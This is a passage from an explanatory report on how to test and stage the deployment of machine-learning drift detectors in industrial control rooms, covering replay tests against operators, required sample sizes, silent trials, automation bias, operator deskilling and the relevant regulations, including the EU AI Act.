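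Most of the replays must also contain no fault, so that the operators don't expect one every time. If the tester mixed the 40 drifts with 360 quiet stretches, and each replay lasted two hours, the replays would take 800 hours. If only one person saw each replay, twenty operators would watch 40 hours each. That is expensive, but probably cheaper than installing an unnecessary detector.

People also differ in how readily they press a button, so the tester can ask for a confidence rating from one to five with each press, then choose the cut-off rating that gives the agreed number of needless suspicions.

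The drop from 30 to 22 may have causes other than missing sensors. Operators at a replay can't call up an extra display, change a setpoint to see what happens, or remember that a technician is testing a valve. The tester can make the replay more like live operation by using the plant's normal trend screens and letting the operators read the shift notes from before the replay began. Repeating the test without the notes would show how much the notes help.

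The gap between 22 and 15 is hard to interpret because experienced operators bring years of knowledge to the stored trends, some of it from walking round the plant or turning valves by hand. If Perby is right that operators "see through" the display to the equipment, they may be using knowledge that no model could learn from the logs alone. The gap still shows that the readings contained enough evidence for someone who knew how to interpret them. To find out what the model lacks, its developers could add plant diagrams or past work orders to its training and see whether the gap shrinks.

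A model could notice as many drifts as the operators without using the same cues. Suppose that the model and the operators with trends each notice 20 of the 40 drifts. If their successes were unrelated, they would have about ten in common. An overlap of 18 would suggest shared cues, but those 18 might just be easy to notice. To check, the tester should run a simple rule or a PCA detector on the same drifts and see whether the overlap persists among the ones it misses.

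Removing a signal gives stronger evidence. For a fouled exchanger, the tester could hide the steam valve's trend from some of the operators and retrain the model without it. If neither those operators nor the model can still detect the fouling, both were probably relying on the valve. If only the model fails, the operators must have had another cue.

### How many drifts does a test need?

A detector that catches all of 30 test drifts sounds excellent, but it could still miss nearly one in ten. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent drifts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject values of p that would make the result less than 5 per cent likely, so the highest rate that remains plausible is

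p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 30 this gives 9.5 per cent. A handy approximation is 3/n.

| Drifts tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A plant with one drift a month would need 25 years to collect 299 drifts, and a single miss would raise the requirement to about 470. Ten similar plants could pool their records and collect 299 in two and a half years, as long as their strainers behave in much the same way.

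Gück and colleagues gathered 44 labelled faults from 36 turbines, in a collection with 89 years of operating data. They selected the recordings, so these numbers can't be used to calculate a fault rate, but they do suggest how much effort it takes to collect labelled faults. Even a detector that caught all 44 could have a true miss rate of 6.6 per cent.

Comparing a model with operators takes many drifts too. Suppose the model detects 20 of 30 drifts first and the operators detect the other ten first. If each were equally likely to be first, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in ten, so the result would be encouraging but not conclusive. Testing whether the model is "at least as early" also requires a tolerance, because a difference of ten seconds doesn't matter. The tester might accept the model if it is no more than five minutes later than the operators. Passing on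 all 30 drifts would then show that the model stays within that limit at least nine times in ten.

Testing more operators doesn't make up for testing too few drifts. Vargas's participants had more than 3,000 chances to respond, but across only four scenarios. That is plenty for comparing displays on those scenarios, but much weaker evidence of how operators would do on a different one.

### Simulated and injected faults

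A simulator can simulate 300 strainer blockages in an afternoon. A model that catches them all probably misses fewer than 1 per cent of the blockages this simulator produces, but real strainers may block differently. If the 300 runs are the same blockage with different random noise, the test is closer to one example than to 300. The tester should vary how fast the blockage builds up, the plant's load, the season and whatever else is happening in the plant.

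Injecting faults into real records keeps the plant's real noise, but it is easy to do badly. To imitate a fouled coil, an engineer has to gradually increase the recorded steam valve opening, leave the temperature unchanged because the controller would have held it, and raise the steam pressure in the coil to match the valve. If she forgets the pressure, the two readings will be inconsistent in a way that real fouling would never produce, and a PCA detector will detect that mistake instead of the fault.

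Injected faults are most useful for finding the smallest fault a detector can detect. Blakely scaled his four levels of severity to the normal range of each signal. At the lowest level, the altered readings stay within the plant's usual range. At the second, they go beyond anything in the record but stay within the permitted limits. At the third, they cluster at the limits, and only the fourth is meant to exceed them. An engineer could vary the speed of a drift in the same way, simulating a strainer that blocks over two hours, then eight, then three days, to find the point at which the model no longer detects it. Operators could watch some of the same altered trends, which would allow a direct comparison between the second and third conditions without waiting years for real drifts.

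The first condition can't use injected faults, because an edited record has no sounds, smells or radio calls from colleagues. Testers also need real drifts to check that the artificial ones are hard enough. If a model catches 95 of 100 injected blockages but only 12 of 20 real ones, the injected blockages were too easy. The result on real blockages is the better guide, even though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

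## Trial in the control room before the model is trusted

A detector can pass every test on stored records and still fail in a control room. Live readings arrive late or with gaps, the plant may have changed since the test data ended, and operators who can see the alerts may watch the plant differently. Staff can find these problems at little risk by first running the model with its alerts hidden from operators, then showing the alerts beside the existing alarms, and only then considering whether operators can watch the plant less closely.

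*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises plants to test an AI system on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in production. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The stages below go further than the guidance and are a proposal. Their lengths suit drifts that develop over hours or days.

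| Stage | Entry condition | Length | What the plant records | What sends the model back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bench test | A frozen model and later data it has never used | Weeks | Drifts caught, false alerts, lead times | Failure to meet the false-alarm budget, or no gain over a simple rule |
| Silent trial | A pass on the plant's most recent records | At least a year | Every alert, every operator suspicion, every confirmed fault | Twice the expected false alerts in a month, or any change to the model |
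| Advice beside the existing alarms | Confirmed drifts that the model caught and the crew noticed later or not at all | At least a year | The same, plus what operators did about each alert | Too many false alerts, alerts that nobody checks, or a fall in what the crew notices unaided |
| Less human watching | Crew and model together catch clearly more than the crew did alone, and a new safety assessment | Open-ended, with a yearly review | The same, plus drills with the model switched off | A failed drill, or a missed drift that the old watch would probably have caught |

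### The silent trial

During a silent trial, the model runs on live data, but its alerts go to a file that control room staff can't open. CISA recommends that plants push data out of the control network instead of giving an AI system a standing connection into it. That arrangement suits a silent trial because the model has no route to the operators' screens.

During the trial, operators log each suspicion when it arises by pressing a button and selecting the equipment. The developers must not see these entries while they can still adjust the model. Whoever later decides whether a drift was real should see the trends and work orders, but not whether the crew or the model flagged it first.

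On the night of the blocked strainer, for example, the operator would have pressed the button at 02:10. If the file had an alert from 01:50, the model was 20 minutes ahead. If there was still no alert by 02:14, when she took over the valve, the tester should record that the crew acted first, not that the model would have missed the fault, because it might have raised an alert at 02:30 had she done nothing.

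The button also affects the result. Operators who know that someone is counting presses may look harder than usual, though this probably fades over a year. Operators who fear that managers will judge them by their wrong guesses will press it less, and leaving names out of the log helps with this.

An engineer outside the control room can review the silent model's alerts every day and phone the crew if people could be at risk, so that a dangerous alert does not go unread. The comparison for a fault ends once the engineer phones the crew about it. A daily review will usually come too late for a fault that develops in two hours, but the plant is no worse off than before it had the model, since all its alarms still work.

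The trial needs a year mainly because of the seasons, since colder feed water can look like fouling. A year is also long enough to measure false alerts. At seven a month, the rate in the earlier example, the plant would collect 84, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. The estimate of missed drifts would be much less precise. With one drift a month, a model that caught all 12 could still miss 22 per cent in the long run.

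CISA tells plants to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives, and a plant can measure both in a silent trial. CISA's guidance includes a hypothetical project to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, but it says only that erroneous alarms should be "rare". A plant should set a maximum false-alarm rate before the trial starts, because afterwards the people who bought the system can regard almost any rate as rare.

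### When operators can see the alerts

A good model can make a plant worse at catching drifts if operators begin to leave the watching to it. Suppose the silent trial shows that the crew notices 75 drifts in 100 and the model catches 60, and that the crew is equally likely to notice a drift whether or not the model catches it. Together they should catch 90, because the crew would notice 30 of the 40 that the model misses. But if operators watch less closely and notice only 12 of those 40, the total is 72, fewer than the crew caught alone. To catch as many drifts as before, the crew would have to notice 15 of the 40, half its former rate.

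Experiments suggest such a fall is realistic. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave volunteers a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to events on their instruments. Some had a computer aid that prompted them, but it gave no prompt for a few events. People without the aid caught about 97 per cent of those events and people with it about 59 per cent, although both groups could see the instruments. If the crew's catch rate for drifts the model missed fell in the same proportion, crew and model together would catch about 78 drifts in 100, and nearly all the benefit of the model would be lost.

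People seem more likely to miss an automatic system's failures when its reliability is steady. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at noticing malfunctions that the system had missed. When people only had to monitor, they noticed these malfunctions very well whatever the system's reliability.

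Neither experiment used plant operators, and a half-hour session poorly represents a twelve-hour shift. But the second result fits what happened at the Brazilian reactor, where a busy crew did not act on the chart of the leaking tank. Operators are most likely to rely on a detector during a start-up or a flood of alarms, which is also when plant conditions differ most from the detector's training data.

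False alerts can instead make operators trust the model too little. When one alert in ten is real, as in the earlier example, there is a 35 per cent chance that a crew's first ten alerts will all be false, and few people would then hurry to check the eleventh. If half the alerts were real, that chance would be about one in a thousand. The plant can watch for a loss of trust by recording how long operators take to open the trend behind an alert, and how many alerts they dismiss without opening it.

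It helps if operators can check an alert on screen, as with ABB's research display, instead of walking across the site. CISA also recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sources, including human senses. If an alert indicates that a pipe has cooled, the best check may be for a field operator to touch the pipe.

The plant should put the alert on a shared screen and include it in the handover. Savchenko, Medema and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Mutual Awareness in Analog vs. Digital Control Rooms*, reviewed the literature on nuclear control rooms and interviewed five experts. In an older room, a supervisor can see which panel an operator has walked to and guess what he is worried about. Operators at separate computer workstations lose that cue and have to tell each other more. An alert that only one person can see would add to this problem. The paper proposes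 a display that shows the supervisor what each operator is working on, but it doesn't report any test of one.

### Retraining on logs that the model has changed

Once operators can see the model's alerts, their responses affect the plant's records. Suppose the strainer blocks again and the model raises an alert at 01:50. The operator starts the spare pump at 01:55, and the outlet valve never opens as far as it did the first time.

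If an operator starts a pump in response to the model's alert, an engineer who later retrains the model on operators' actions would mistake the pump start for evidence of the operator's own suspicion. The new model would then partly learn to predict the old model's alerts. Drifts that the model misses and the crew no longer looks for would also enter the archive as normal running, so the next model would learn to treat them as normal.

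The plant can prevent much of this by logging every alert with its time and the model version. CISA advises giving an AI system its own identity in the logs, distinct from any human user or ordinary machine, so that people can trace its decisions. With the alert times logged, the engineer can use only suspicions that came before any alert. She should also keep the silent trial's records as a permanent test set, because they are the last ones the model did not affect.

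For equipment where noticing a problem late does little harm, the plant could keep hiding a random tenth of the alerts. It could then still measure what operators notice unaided, which analysis can't recover once every alert is shown.

### Losing the skill that serves as backup

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) explains why plants can't assume that operators will take over competently when automation fails. People learn to control a process by doing it and seeing what happens, and they lose the skill when they stop. An operator who has spent years only monitoring may therefore be out of practice, however experienced he once was. He also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

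She also pointed out that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that background. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. A simulator can't prepare operators for faults its designers didn't foresee.

Her argument was mainly about controlling and diagnosing, but it plausibly applies to noticing too. An operator who no longer pages through the trends will gradually forget what they normally look like. Savchenko and colleagues list lost skills, passive processing of information and complacency among the effects of relying on automation, and say these can leave operators unable to run the plant manually. CISA also warns of this loss of skills. None of them measured how fast it happens, so a plant should measure it itself, for example by replaying recorded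 drifts to operators once a quarter with the model switched off and comparing their results with those from the silent trial.

However, early alerts could teach new operators what to look for. With one drift a month and four crews, each crew is on shift for about three drifts a year, so an operator with five years' experience has been present for about 15. A trainee could study 40 recorded drifts in a few weeks.

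The only evidence for this is the opinions of staff at Port Arthur and Yokkaichi. Nobody there tested whether trainees later noticed more without the system.

Whether trainees learn to notice trouble themselves probably depends on how the plant uses the alerts. A trainee who waits for the alert and then reads the explanation is practising how to respond to alerts. To practise noticing trouble, he could first mark on the trend where he would have become suspicious, and only then see when the model raised its alert. A plant could compare the two methods by training half its new operators each way and testing both groups on replays without the model.

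### When to test again

Approval applies to a particular model in a particular plant, and both change. CISA warns that changes to the production process can produce data unlike the model's training data, which can make the model less accurate. This can cause a surge of false alerts, like the one on the water treatment testbed.

Operators can easily notice extra alerts, but they may not notice when a model becomes less sensitive. Suppose the plant replaces the fouled exchanger with a more efficient one, and the steam valve now averages 44 per cent open instead of 50. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the old model treats 44 as three standard deviations too low and raises false alerts. Then the new exchanger begins to foul. At the earlier rate, the valve takes about a month to creep from 44 to 50, and during that month the model scores its readings as more normal because they are returning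 to the old average. An operator might take the end of the false alerts as proof that the model is working properly.

| Change | Likely effect on the model | Test before operators rely on its alerts again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sensor fails or drifts | False alerts, or none because a frozen signal looks steady | Mark the affected equipment as unmonitored, and replay known faults without that sensor |
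| New or cleaned equipment | A new normal position for valves and temperatures | Refit the model, then run that unit silently until it has covered the usual loads |
| New catalyst or feed | Many relationships between signals shift together | Run silently through the change and, for a feed, through each mixture the plant will use |
| New controller tuning or historian settings | The size and rhythm of normal fluctuations change | Check the false-alert rate and the smallest detectable drift |
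| A retrained or updated model | It may miss faults that the old version caught | Repeat the bench test, then run it silently beside the old version |

CISA also tells plants to set thresholds for going back to their non-AI systems. With seven false alerts expected a month, 14 is a reasonable threshold, because chance alone would produce that many only about once in 80 months. Missed drifts are too rare for a rule like this. The plant can instead add a small artificial drift to a copy of the live data every week and check that the model flags it.

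A plant can easily go back to working without the model only if the old system still exists. While the model only advises, the crew can go back by switching off a display. Once the plant has cut the number of people watching, it also has to find experienced operators, perhaps at short notice.

### What standards and regulators require

Engineers have long distinguished tools that inform operators from functions that keep people safe. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, covers automatic functions such as shutting off the steam when pressure in a vessel gets too high. It grades these functions by how often they may fail when needed. The lowest grade requires fewer than one failure in ten demands, and the next requires fewer than one in a hundred. Engineers must also document each function's design, test the function regularly and control every later change.

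Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a valve or relay from the records of many similar parts. But a learned model's mistakes depend on the state of the plant, so its developers must rely almost entirely on tests. By the earlier formula, the model would have to catch 29 drifts without a miss to show that it misses fewer than one in ten. To show that it misses fewer than one in a hundred, it would have to catch 299 without a miss, which would take decades at one plant.

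An advisory detector avoids this burden because the safety case, the written argument that the plant is safe enough, remains valid with the detector switched off. If the detector misses a drift, the operators may still notice it, the alarm should sound, and the safety system should shut the plant down.

Nuclear regulators also look at how much people depend on the machine. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan for AI, which runs to 2027, describes four levels of use. The machine assists human decisions at the first level, augments them at the second, makes them under human supervision at the third, and makes them alone at the fourth. The Canadian, British and American regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear plants in 2024. These principles are guidance, and a plant that wants to use a model for safety still has to satisfy the ordinary nuclear rules.

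CISA's guidance, which is also voluntary, advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies admit that international AI standards mostly concern office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that plants require.

### The EU AI Act

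The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main requirements for control rooms, which apply to "high-risk" systems, have not yet taken effect. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, these systems include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This can cover AI in a power station. Refineries and chemical plants are not listed as such, but a detector used in one could still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

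The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. A system already in use before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

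The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record keeping among the duties for high-risk systems. Companies can show compliance most easily by following official European standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline reports that the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development.

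Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The supplier determines the intended purpose. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or non-safety aspects of performance doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this idea to examples of detectors, only some of which are classed as high-risk. An AI system that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and the grid can run safely without it. A robot that patrols a heating plant and can only detect problems is not high-risk either. But a system that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions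 about critical functions such as shutdown procedures. A system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water is also high-risk, although it too only gives a warning. The draft appeared in May, two months before the new definition took effect.

The exemption for warnings depends on the other safeguards. If a power station introduces a detector to supplement its operators' monitoring and later halves the number of people watching because the detector works well, the plant can no longer run as safely without it. A missed drift might then go unnoticed until an alarm sounds or the safety system has to act. Under the second half of the definition, the detector could have become a safety component even though its software is unchanged.

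A company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the supplier's duties under the Act. The amended text normally obliges the original supplier to hand over technical documentation and information about known failures, but not if the supplier had clearly specified that customers were not to turn the system into a high-risk one. A plant that hopes to reduce its watch one day should check for that clause before it buys the detector.
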